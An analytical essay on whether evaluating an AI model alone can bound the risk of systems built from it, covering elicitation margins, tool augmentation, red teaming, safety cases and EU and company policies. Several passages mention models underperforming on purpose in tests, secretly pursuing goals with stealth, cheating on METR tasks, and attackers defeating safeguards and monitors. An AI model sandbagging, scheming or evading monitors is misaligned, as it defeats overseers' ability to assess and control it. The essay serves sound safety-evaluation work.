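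The essay *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?* uses Semgrep's results to argue that AISLE's study should not change anyone's view of Mythos. It says the models mostly failed even when shown the right function. That is true only by Semgrep's strictest standard, which required a complete explanation, and it understates how much narrowing the search helped. By the looser standard, these models could often do the analysis once something else had found the function.

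AISLE has stronger evidence for what its system can do than for what small models can do. Fort reports that the system found more than 180 externally confirmed flaws in over 30 software projects, but it used a range of models, including Anthropic's. Fort later argued in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that AISLE matches Mythos at finding and fixing flaws, but did not claim that it does so at writing exploits. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it sells access to its models.

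The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and found a clear advance in exploit development, where Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). The evidence on discovering flaws was less clear. Serious flaws reported by 21 organisations rose to 262% above their 2025 baseline in May, but spending on the search had also risen sharply, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

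The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked software library, had already used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier systems were already very good. But the flaws those systems could find had already been removed, so the result measures what Mythos Preview added to their work, not how the models would compare if each started on the same unchecked code with the same budget.

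## Can testing the model alone bound the risk of the deployed system?

Dividing credit between a model and its tools only makes sense for a system that already exists. A developer deciding whether to release a model also has to consider systems that others will build from it later, perhaps with tools that don't exist yet. How well tests of the model alone can bound that risk depends on whether the danger would come from a latent ability or an added one.

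### The worst system somebody could build

Let *M* be the model, *a* an augmentation, and *R*(*M* + *a*) the risk of the system they make together. Somebody who wants to misuse the model will choose whichever augmentation works best for them, so the risk that matters is

*R*ₘₐₓ(*b*, *t*) = the largest *R*(*M* + *a*) for any *a* in *A*(*b*, *t*)

where *A*(*b*, *t*) is the set of augmentations that a person with budget *b* can reach at date *t*. The budget covers money, computing time, skill and the number of attempts the person can make. The date matters because the set also depends on the *inventory*, which is all the tools, documents, data and other models that the person could get at that time.

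An evaluator can try only some of these augmentations and report the highest risk found. Apart from measurement error, that figure can't exceed *R*ₘₐₓ, but it may be far below it. Testing the bare model with one plain prompt covers only one member of the set. Testing every member is impractical even for a small inventory, since 20 tools allow more than a million combinations.

Running more tests doesn't help much if the dangerous conditions rarely come up in testing. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves this for models whose outputs depend on hidden internal variables that are rare in tests but common in use. An evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs can't reliably estimate the risk in deployment while the expected number of triggers in testing (the number of tests times the chance that each one triggers the behaviour) stays small. If each test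 has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering the behaviour, an evaluator who runs 10,000 tests has a 37% chance of never seeing it.

### What success and failure prove

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can set a lower bound on what an AI system can do but not an upper bound. If a system completes a task without cheating or a leaked answer, at least one system built from its model has the ability. If it fails, the evaluator learns only that this particular system failed.

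One example comes from CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes exploiting buffer overflows, a common kind of software flaw. GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of them. With a later scaffold from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in one attempt and 100% when allowed several. Anyone who had taken the first score as an upper limit would have underestimated the model by a factor of 14 or more. The comparison doesn't separate better prompting from extra computation or new tools, so we can't tell from it how much of the ability was latent.

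Researchers broadly accept this limitation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour they find is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible.

For misuse, evaluators need to consider only what people could get a model to do. Barnett and Thiergart think risk is harder to bound when a system acts on its own, because it might use abilities that its testers never brought out. A model might also underperform on purpose during a test, which would make its failures even weaker evidence that it lacks an ability.

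### A task with four steps

A hypothetical dangerous task shows why it matters whether an ability is latent or added. The task has four steps, all of which must succeed. The table gives the chance that each step succeeds once the earlier ones have, and the product of the four, which is the chance that the whole task succeeds.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
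| Model as tested | 90% | 80% | 1% | 70% | 0.5% |
| Better elicited | 95% | 90% | 3% | 85% | 2.2% |
| As tested, plus a tool for step 3 | 90% | 80% | 95% | 70% | 48% |
| Better elicited, plus the tool | 95% | 90% | 95% | 85% | 69% |

A cautious evaluator who measured a 0.5% success rate might allow a tenfold margin and assume the rate is at most 5%. That margin covers better elicitation, which multiplies the rate by about 4, but not the tool, which multiplies it by 95.

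The evaluator could have studied the model for years without predicting that jump, because the 95% comes from the tool. Tests of the model, plus a margin for imperfect testing, can therefore support a limit on what elicitation can achieve, such as "under 5% with better prompts and fine-tuning", and that limit may hold for as long as the weights stay the same. A limit on what additions can achieve must also state which inventory it covers and on what date, because "under 5% with any tool" stops being true once somebody releases the tool for step three.

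Even the limit on elicitation holds only for a stated number of attempts. If attempts are independent, eleven are enough to raise the chance of at least one success above 5%, and 100 raise it to about 40%. Someone who could retry just step three, and recognise when it had worked, would do nearly as well without a new tool for that step. With 100 tries at it, the step's success rate rises to 63% and the whole task's to 32%.

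### How large a margin does elicitation need?

Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured what an attacker could gain with a small computing budget and no outside help. Their agent used an open 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model to solve security puzzles from a competition for high-school students. On 36 test puzzles, it succeeded in 58% of single attempts. They then improved it in five ways:

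- making repeated attempts at each puzzle
- allowing more rounds of interaction in each attempt
- having the model rewrite the task prompt after a failure
- fine-tuning the model on 33 of its own successful solutions
- having the model redesign the agent's workflow

The best result from eight hours on one high-end graphics processor, costing less than $36, was over 81%, more than 40% above the baseline. Rewriting the prompt after each failure worked best. Because it beat plain repetition, even pass@k with a large k can understate what a cheap, simple change would achieve. Fine-tuning for five passes through the data also helped with new puzzles, but ten passes made the model's attempts less varied.

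Part of the gain comes from counting several attempts where the baseline counted one. That is reasonable for a puzzle that an attacker can restart freely, but not for a login page that locks the account after a few failures. Wei and colleagues therefore want separate assessments for targets that reset and targets that don't. They also recommend raising the number of attempts and rounds until the score stops improving, and showing that it has.

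A score of 58% can't even double, so a 40% gain from there is a poor test of whether a tenfold margin is large enough. Odds allow a fairer comparison between easy and hard tasks. Going from 58% to 81% roughly triples the odds of success, and tripling the odds of a 1% step raises its chance of success to about 3%, as in the imaginary example. Starace cites a forecasting study with a similar result, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of coding tasks with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation, a little more than a threefold rise in the odds.

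The CyberSecEval gain, from 5% to 71%, is much larger. It multiplies the odds by about 46, which would raise step three from 1% to 32% and the whole task to 16%. A tenfold margin is therefore reasonable only after a serious attempt at elicitation, and gives little protection when added to a score from one plain prompt.

The margin may be shrinking for newer models. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) reports that, for models that already use tools well, adding planners, search trees or several cooperating workers to a plain coding agent helped little and often made results worse. The paper suggests that developers' own training has replaced much of what hand-built scaffolds used to add. This is encouraging for evaluators of coding agents, but it may not carry over to tasks that developers haven't trained for. The choice of setup still changed GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3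 by almost 30 points.

Predicting later improvements is harder still. In a write-up for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, Eli and Joel extended Davidson and colleagues' estimates of compute-equivalent gain to estimate how fast such improvements arrive. They call their estimates very rough and conclude that the existing data are insufficient. One of their main open questions is how well improvements combine. Two techniques that each bring a fivefold gain might bring a 25-fold gain together, or only a fivefold gain if both fix the same weakness. A tenfold margin would be enough only in the second case.

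### Testing with the strongest tools available

One way to cover additions as well is to test the model after giving it the best available tools and training it for the dangerous task. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before releasing the weights of its gpt-oss models. For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss by reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating threats, with a web browser available. For cybersecurity, it trained gpt-oss as a coding agent on hacking competitions.

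The retrained models still performed worse than OpenAI o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its own "High" risk level in both areas. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the larger model did not reach that level even with the company's own training methods, which it calls field-leading. Testing retrained models provides far better evidence than testing the released model as it stands. But the comparison with o3 is only as reliable as OpenAI's assessment of o3. It also can't cover tools that appeared after August 2025, and nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded.

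The approach works best when the weights stay on the developer's servers and the tools and safeguards don't change. The developer can then ask a *red team*, a group that plays the attacker, to try to get harmful results from the system. If the red team is more capable than any real attacker, its failure is good evidence that the attacker would fail too. A hundred full-time specialists probably outmatch one person working alone, but they don't outmatch everyone who might download an open model over the following five years.

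Barnett and Thiergart set the same condition, that evaluators must be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Evaluators can gain an advantage from access to versions of the model without safety training, or from permission to fine-tune it, but they lose that advantage if somebody steals the weights. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that evaluators could match a government with large resources and specialised expertise, and note that outsiders can't easily find out what such a government can do.

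Skill also can't make up for a missing tool. In the imaginary task, a brilliant red team without the tool for step three might raise the model's success rate to 2.2%, while a mediocre attacker who has the tool reaches 48%. If a red team is better than the attacker at prompting and fine-tuning, its results therefore bound what the attacker can gain from elicitation, but they bound the gain from additions only if the red team also has everything the attacker could add. Private datasets and unpublished software make that condition hard to meet. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to account for the tools and scaffolding in "the current ecosystem", which at least makes clear that the result applies only to what was available at the time of testing.

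### Finding a step that stays out of reach

A safety argument doesn't have to cover every augmentation if every route to harm includes a step that nobody can complete. The chance of finishing a task can't be higher than the chance of completing its hardest step. If nothing could raise the chance of completing one step above 1%, the chance of finishing the whole task couldn't exceed 1% either, even if every other step were certain to succeed.

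Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, call this an *inability* argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Total inability to cause a catastrophe is one of the four grounds they discuss. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how a developer might argue inability for the risk of cyberattacks. The developer describes how attacks could cause harm, chooses test tasks that stand in for the necessary abilities, specifies the test conditions and links the results to the claim that the model's abilities pose no unacceptable risk.

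The argument fails if the step is unnecessary. Google DeepMind argued in a safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing goals of its own. The safety case claimed that this would take both awareness of its situation and stealth at the level of the best humans, and that the model lacked enough of at least one of these. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) challenges the first claim with two accidents. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after installing faulty code that sent millions of orders in 45 minutes.

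Neither accident required stealth. A single accepted change was enough in each, made by someone with access to an important system whose ordinary checks failed. DeepMind could reply that a model trying to do harm repeatedly would face growing suspicion and would then need stealth, but the claim that stealth is necessary still needs more support than it had.

The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the "AI model" in DeepMind's argument was only the language model or included scaffolds, long-term memory and tools. The argument depends on which was meant, because a test showing that the language model alone can't do step three doesn't show that a system with a tool for that step can't do it.

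The step has to be out of reach for every combination of the model and what is in the inventory, so checking the two separately isn't enough either. A strong model may fail without a tool, and a script may fail with it, but the model and the tool together may succeed. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model might learn the missing part from material in its prompt, so anyone who gives it a good manual may get it to complete a step that it barely fails today.

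Some steps are much easier to defend, such as a payment that requires a company's credentials. Without the credentials, even a more capable model can't make the payment, as long as they stay secret and there is no other way to get the money. Knowledge is harder to withhold than access. O'Brien and colleagues filtered knowledge out of a model's training data, but a few abstracts restored most of it.

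### Restricting access and testing again

If no single test can cover future changes, a developer can restrict what the model connects to and repeat the tests whenever something changes. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), engineers in other industries keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until they take the system out of service. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro includes the assumption that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular round of tests won't reach the corresponding critical level either. DeepMind's reviewers were fundamentally concerned that the company would be actively working to add many of the abilities that could undermine its safety case. They want the company to explain in the case what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

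METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is an example of an upper limit with an expiry date. In November 2025, METR estimated the model's *time horizon* at 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning that it succeeds half the time on software tasks that take a person that long. METR then used the growth rate of earlier OpenAI models to project the time horizon by April 2026. Its high-end estimate, the 97.5th percentile of the projections, was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured value.

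METR judged that agents at that level would still be very unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold or to survive and copy themselves without human help. It named conditions that could make this judgment wrong, such as an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power. It also tested two other scaffolds, and both seemed to do worse. For techniques it couldn't see, METR relied on OpenAI's assurance, which it did not verify, that the company had shared any elicitation method or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.

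Seven months later, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it scored cheating. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026), counting cheating attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, which is beyond the range where METR trusts its test. The same choice had moved the estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. A tenfold safety margin would be too small to cover a 24-fold difference from scoring alone, even before anyone added tools to the model. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* proposes looking at other evidence, including incidents inside AI companies and how much AI speeds up their research.

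Retesting also requires somebody to notice the change. A developer knows when it adds a browser to its own product, but it may not know that a customer has connected the model to a laboratory robot, or that a university has published a program that performs step three. Customers who use the model over the internet can build any scaffold around it and copy its answers into software the developer never sees. Restricting access to the weights therefore doesn't give the developer control over the inventory.

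If a dangerous new tool appears, the developer can still change the model, add a filter or close accounts. The risk is highest between the tool's release and that response, so retesting every six months can leave a gap of nearly six months. If the model's weights are open or have been stolen, the developer can retest it and warn people about the danger but can't withdraw it.

### Is safety a property of the model?

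These difficulties support a broader argument against judging safety by the model alone. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that most questions about safety have no answer until we specify where and how people will use the model, though they allow a few exceptions. Their argument is mainly about misuse.

Phishing is one example. A criminal sends an email that leads the victim to a malicious page, but the email itself may be an ordinary request to click a link and meet a deadline. The model writes the email without seeing the page, so it can't refuse criminals without refusing everyone who asks for such an email. Email scanners and lists of dangerous websites are better placed to stop the attack because they can be used to check the link.

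Narayanan and Kapoor accept exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also see a role for red teaming, which they think should track the new attacks AI makes possible so that defenders have time to prepare. They think independent groups should lead this work because a developer has little incentive to discover that its product is very useful for hacking.

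In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen O'Keefe (2024) replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its surroundings. O'Keefe thinks finding the best place to intervene takes skill, and that blanket statements ruling out one of them don't help. Narayanan and Kapoor allow exceptions, so the disagreement is largely about how common those exceptions are.

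The four-step task shows when a change to the model is worth making. Suppose a developer alters the weights to lower the model's success rate at step one from 90% to 9%. The success rate of the system with the tool for step three then falls from 48% to 4.8%, even though the developer knew nothing about the tool. The change protects against every augmentation that leaves step one to the model. It fails if somebody can restore the ability by fine-tuning or get a different tool for step one. Such a change also doesn't help with phishing emails, because the dangerous ability and the useful one are the same.

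Evidence from AI agents partly supports both sides. *OpenSkillRisk* (2026) tested 15 agent systems with risky third-party "skills", add-ons that extend what an agent can do. With the harness held fixed, stronger models were generally safer, which supports O'Keefe. But a capable model wasn't enough by itself, and the paper concludes that the harness must also control what the agent executes. Ten of the 15 systems carried out more unsafe actions and recognised fewer risks when the danger lay inside a normal-looking request than when the instructions were openly malicious.

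In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue for testing systems. They express a deployed system's behaviour as *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the model, *S* is everything built around it and *C* is the setting, including its users and who oversees them. For example, two hospitals might use the same weights to answer questions about drug interactions. If one passes on the model's first reply and the other requires the model to ask about allergies and current medicines before it recommends anything, no test of *M* alone can distinguish the two systems.

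They also compared three models with four kinds of scaffold in 180 transcripts. A prompt designed to help users check the answers raised one model's score to the top of the scale but didn't change another's. A safety feature's success with one model is therefore weak evidence that it will work with the next.

Engineers have faced the same problem with ordinary machine parts. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe a car-industry standard that allows engineers to analyse a component separately from the vehicle it will go into. They have found this difficult even for an electric motor, because the analysis has to cover every possible arrangement, such as a motor in each wheel or a single motor on the rear axle. A language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

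A test result for one component can still be useful if the developer states what the rest of the system must be like for the result to hold. Barnett and Thiergart argue in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that regulators should require developers to identify and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including the assumption that they elicited the model's abilities adequately. When the component is a model, the stated assumptions should also include the inventory of the rest of the system.

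### Safety scores with and without a scaffold

If scaffolds routinely changed how safely a model behaves, scores for the bare model would be of little use even for ordinary products. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested whether they do, using six models and four benchmarks. The benchmarks covered social bias, common misconceptions, refusing the right requests, and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds. Gringras collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112 after exclusions.

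Two of the scaffolds made almost no difference on average. ReAct, which alternates reasoning and actions, and a scaffold that adds a second copy of the model as a critic each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points. The third scaffold, map-reduce, has the model split a question into parts, answer each separately and combine the results. It lowered the share of safe answers by 7.3 points.

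Most of the benchmarks used multiple-choice questions, and splitting a question usually removed the answer options. In a sample of 150 questions, 75 contained options, but at most five prompts at any stage of the split still had them. This left the model answering an open question, and the format alone can change scores a great deal. Switching from multiple choice to open answers raised the score by 4.8 points on the bias benchmark and by 19.6 on sycophancy. Gringras scored the two formats by different methods, so these increases don't mean that the model became safer.

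In a separate experiment, Gringras gave the full question to three copies of the model and combined their answers. This scaffold hardly changed accuracy when the answer format stayed the same. With multiple choice, the models got 772 of 1,100 answers right both with and without it. With open answers, they got 837 right with it and 843 without.

The averages hide large differences between models, however. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A company that relied on the average would have misjudged both models. Gringras concludes that evaluators need to test each configuration.

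These results provide little evidence about added capabilities. The scaffolds had no web search, retrieval or other outside tools. ReAct had only a calculator, a scratchpad and a way to search the text of the prompt, and the models used these in about a quarter of the runs. The benchmarks also measure how a model usually responds to ordinary questions, whereas *R*ₘₐₓ depends on what a determined person can make a system do. A bare-model score can therefore be a decent guide to the average behaviour of a simple chatbot without bounding the risk from misuse.

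### Safeguards that make a system safer than its model

Some additions lower the risk. A developer can filter requests, check outputs, limit which tools the model may call, or require a person to approve payments. For agents that work for long periods, OpenAI describes a separate monitor that reviews the agent's whole sequence of actions for signs that it is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user. A test of the model alone would leave out this protection and overstate the product's risk.

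In the formula, a safeguard reduces the risk only if the person misusing the system can't remove it. Someone who uses a model through the developer's website has to get past the filters, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without them. For an open model, *R*ₘₐₓ therefore still includes every version without safeguards.

Safeguards also need testing against people trying to defeat them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a competition in which participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. A monitor that stops nine out of ten otherwise successful attempts would lower the success rate of the system with the tool for step three from 48% to 4.8%. But an attacker who can make 20 independent attempts would still have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

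Closing the attacker's account after the first few blocked attempts would prevent most of that increase. In a related argument for closed models, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company that can review hundreds of requests from one account has much more evidence of what the user is doing than a model has when deciding whether to answer a single request.

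## What do developers and regulators actually test?

Before releasing a model, a developer could test the bare model, the model in a scaffold, the model with search and other tools, a version retrained for a dangerous task, or the finished product. For the most dangerous abilities, the large developers' policies call for testing much more than the bare model. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy on risks of severe harm, OpenAI tests with its strongest system settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that almost never refuses. It adds fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights. OpenAI assesses the product's safeguards separately, so the capability tests estimate what someone could do after bypassing those safeguards.

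### When EU law counts tools as part of a model

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models separately from AI systems, so the developer of a model has different duties from a company that builds a product from it. The strictest duties for models apply to those with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced models on the market. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

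Developers can meet these duties by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for general-purpose AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the legal duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code for the most advanced models, applies to models and not to AI systems, but in practice the duty to assess a model extends to several of the systems built from it. Developers who sign the chapter accept that they should also consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, the system architecture, the software that might surround the model and the computing power available when it runs. Under the glossary, one "model" can have many versions, including versions with different tools, fine-tuning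 or safeguards. Risk assessments generally have to cover the most advanced versions, their counterparts with few or no safeguards, and the versions in wide use.

### Appendix 3.2

In Appendix 3.2 of the Code, which covers elicitation, developers promise to use techniques that are at least state of the art. This is meant to keep them from underestimating the model and make the model less likely to deceive them by failing on purpose. Examples include prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and changing the scaffold, the tools or the computing time per task.

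The appendix also sets two minimum standards. Testers must be able to elicit as much capability from the model as the people likely to misuse it could in the scenario being studied. They must also match the model's expected use, with equivalent scaffolds or tools. Expected use includes any integration the developer is planning or considering. It also includes integrations people already use with similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

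Suppose the tool for step three of the imaginary dangerous task is already on sale, and another company's customers have connected it to a similar model. A developer who knows this and can't rule out the same use must test with the tool. If the tool exists only in one university laboratory, the duty to test with it depends on whether a likely misuser could get it. If nobody has built it yet, no test can include it, and the Code has to rely on later reassessment.

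The Code doesn't separate latent capabilities from added ones. Its glossary defines elicitation as work that enhances a model's capabilities, tendencies, affordances or effects, so that evaluators can measure the full range that people are likely to attain. Giving a model a browser therefore counts as elicitation, even when the browser supplies facts the weights lack. This is sensible for a regulator, because the harm is the same either way. But no one can tell from a single combined score which part of the result will go out of date when new tools appear.

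Testing also depends heavily on how capable the likely misuser is, but Appendix 3.2 gives no figure for this. The glossary describes outsiders who attack a company's security as about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. Wei and colleagues raised an agent's success rate from 58% to over 81% in eight hours for less than $36. The same model could therefore get very different results depending on whether the test matched a hobbyist or a professional team.

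The Code is more specific about evaluators' working conditions. Evaluators should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, access to its internal activity and written reasoning. They also need enough computing power to repeat their runs, and enough engineering help to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores. Without that help, a scaffold fault like the one Liu and Han found in OpenCode could be mistaken for a lack of ability. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests.

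Independent outside evaluators must test the model too, unless the developer searched early and found nobody qualified, or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. For the second exception, the model must score no higher than the earlier one on simple benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm, and there must be no known difference, in affordances for example, that could materially raise the risk. Benchmarks alone would be a poor basis for this exception. In the imaginary comparison of a weak and a strong model, the two differed by 3 points without the tool and by 50 with it.

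### The one-third criterion

A company that modifies somebody else's model can become the provider of a new one, with a model developer's duties. Under the indicative criterion in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 calculations to train, the modification would need more than 10^25, which is also the Act's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

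This criterion is a poor measure of added capability. The fine-tuning method that Sharkey and colleagues cite used between 0.1% and 1% of a model's original training compute to improve it drastically. O'Brien and colleagues taught filtered models some of the missing biology with less than 0.1% as many tokens as the original training used. A new scaffold, a search engine or a laboratory robot can add capability without any training compute. And a company could use far more than a third of the original compute to teach a model a new language without making it any more dangerous.

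The criterion has practical advantages. A company can estimate its compute before it starts, and small firms that adapt a model don't take on duties written for a few large developers. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have those duties. Although compute is a reasonable guide to which companies can afford a full risk assessment, it is a poor way to identify whose change made a system dangerous.

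### How much room the companies leave for improvement

OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving. It says it accounts for this uncertainty, but it gives no number. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with Californian and EU law. In it, the company also commits to "appropriate safety margins". For example, it has treated some models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it couldn't rule that out.

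Anthropic's earlier rules set numerical requirements, including spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer, according to the list of past changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024, Anthropic replaced these with more general requirements to match the efforts of likely adversaries and to estimate informally how further research would change the results. It explained that specific methods can go out of date and that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. The version in force since July 2026 specifies what Anthropic must publish about its tests and when, but has no comparable rule for how much effort to put into elicitation.

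Google DeepMind also began with numerical triggers for retesting. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), the company aimed to retest after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. A safety buffer in its early-warning tests was meant to cover the time between rounds. Those tests are still the core of its approach, but Google DeepMind (2025) describes broader assessments that now accompany them and end in an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. The current *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, April 2026) adds another set of capability levels to track.

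On many benchmarks, a sixfold margin is smaller than the gain over a bare model that Davidson and colleagues estimated for step-by-step prompting alone. The margin would have been too small in 2023 for a company that tested only the bare model. A company that already tests with written reasoning and good tools has counted much of the improvement, so its margin only has to cover what people discover afterwards.

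### What triggers a new test

The next table compares what OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to do when something changes.

| Change | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The company releases a much more capable model | New tests before release | Published analysis of the model's risks |
| The company adds major features or allows fine-tuning | New tests if its earlier reports no longer apply | Next regular Risk Report |
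| Somebody else releases a better tool or scaffold | Reassessment "as needed" | Next regular Risk Report |
| Nothing in particular | A check every six months on whether to update its report under EU rules | Risk Report every three to six months |

The third row is the weakest, and it matters most for added capabilities. OpenAI says it watches for new elicitation techniques. For models under the EU Act, its general rule is to update a model's report if something has materially undermined the reasons for accepting the risk, which could include a customer's new tool. But its examples are further training, serious incidents and integrations into OpenAI's own systems. At the six-monthly check, it also considers an update unnecessary if "the model's capabilities have not materially changed". Read narrowly, this would exempt a model whose weights were unchanged, even if outsiders had since connected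 it to a powerful new tool.

Anthropic's Risk Reports cover its models and actions up to a date no more than 30 days before publication. If a dangerous tool appeared just after that date and the next report came six months after the last, almost seven months could pass without a public analysis of the tool. Anthropic could respond sooner. It commits to publishing a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but a third party's tool doesn't trigger that commitment.

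OpenAI commits to recording the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. For the four-step task, it could write "valid until a tool exists that completes step three". Staff would then know what to look out for between scheduled reviews.

OpenAI and Anthropic also define some thresholds relative to a fixed year, which avoids the moving baseline that makes marginal risk hard to track. A model crosses one of OpenAI's thresholds if it meaningfully helps novices make known biological or chemical threats, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. The baseline for Anthropic's novel weapons threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

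Competitors can still affect the decision. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first judge that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, then announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. At Anthropic, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must approve any Risk Report in which marginal risk plays a major part in the decision to go ahead.

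### Astra's rating depends on tools

OpenAI defines its highest capability level, Critical, partly by what a model can do with tools. In cybersecurity, a model can reach this level if "tool-augmented" versions can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. In biology, a model can reach it by completing the whole production cycle of a biological threat when connected to tools and equipment.

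In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra, an upcoming model, might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that it did, the first time the company had given any model this rating. OpenAI says Astra has this ability "with the right tools and access".

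That makes it a rating of the systems people could build from Astra, which is what developers need to know when deciding whether to release it. It doesn't establish how much of the ability comes from the weights. Testing an older model with the same tools would help show that. If the older model did nearly as well, restricting the tools might protect people better than restricting Astra. If it failed badly, access to Astra would matter more.

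OpenAI was still changing its rules while applying them. In April 2025, the company said it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, and would halt further development at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the rewrite was under way after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold. The company's new monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs.

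### Training gpt-oss to be dangerous

OpenAI's policy calls for fine-tuning in capability tests when the company plans to release a model's weights, since anyone who downloads them can retrain the model. Wallace and colleagues tested gpt-oss this way, using a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They combined further training with tools, including a web browser for the biology tasks.

OpenAI compared the retrained models with its closed model o3 to assess how dangerous gpt-oss could be in absolute terms. It also compared them with open models that people could already download, to assess marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues found in the second comparison that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biology capabilities of open models but did not substantially advance them.

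Including the browser was important because an attacker would certainly have one. But a browser mostly supplies published information and can't replace specialised biology software or laboratory equipment, so the biology result gives little evidence about a system that also has those. OpenAI could repeat the study whenever such software improves, to see whether the risk has grown.

Testing a closed model without capability-directed fine-tuning is reasonable only while outsiders can't change its weights. OpenAI recognises part of this problem, since letting customers fine-tune a model can require new tests. Theft is harder to plan for because a thief could retrain the model without telling anyone, and the earlier tests would not have covered the result. The Code lists fine-tuning as an example technique for every model with systemic risk, whether or not the weights are public, but does not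 require it.

### The UK's protocol for elicitation experiments

Government evaluators face many of the same choices. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the UK's AI Security Institute standardised them across its teams. Its techniques include better prompts, access to a command line or the internet, choosing the best of several answers, scaffolds, and groups of models that criticise one another. The institute describes all of these as ways to unlock or enhance latent abilities, although internet access can also add new ones.

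Under the protocol, researchers first choose a suitable baseline and a type of analysis, and run a pilot study. They look for obvious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly and try prompting techniques until they run out of promising ones. They report negative results too, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments.

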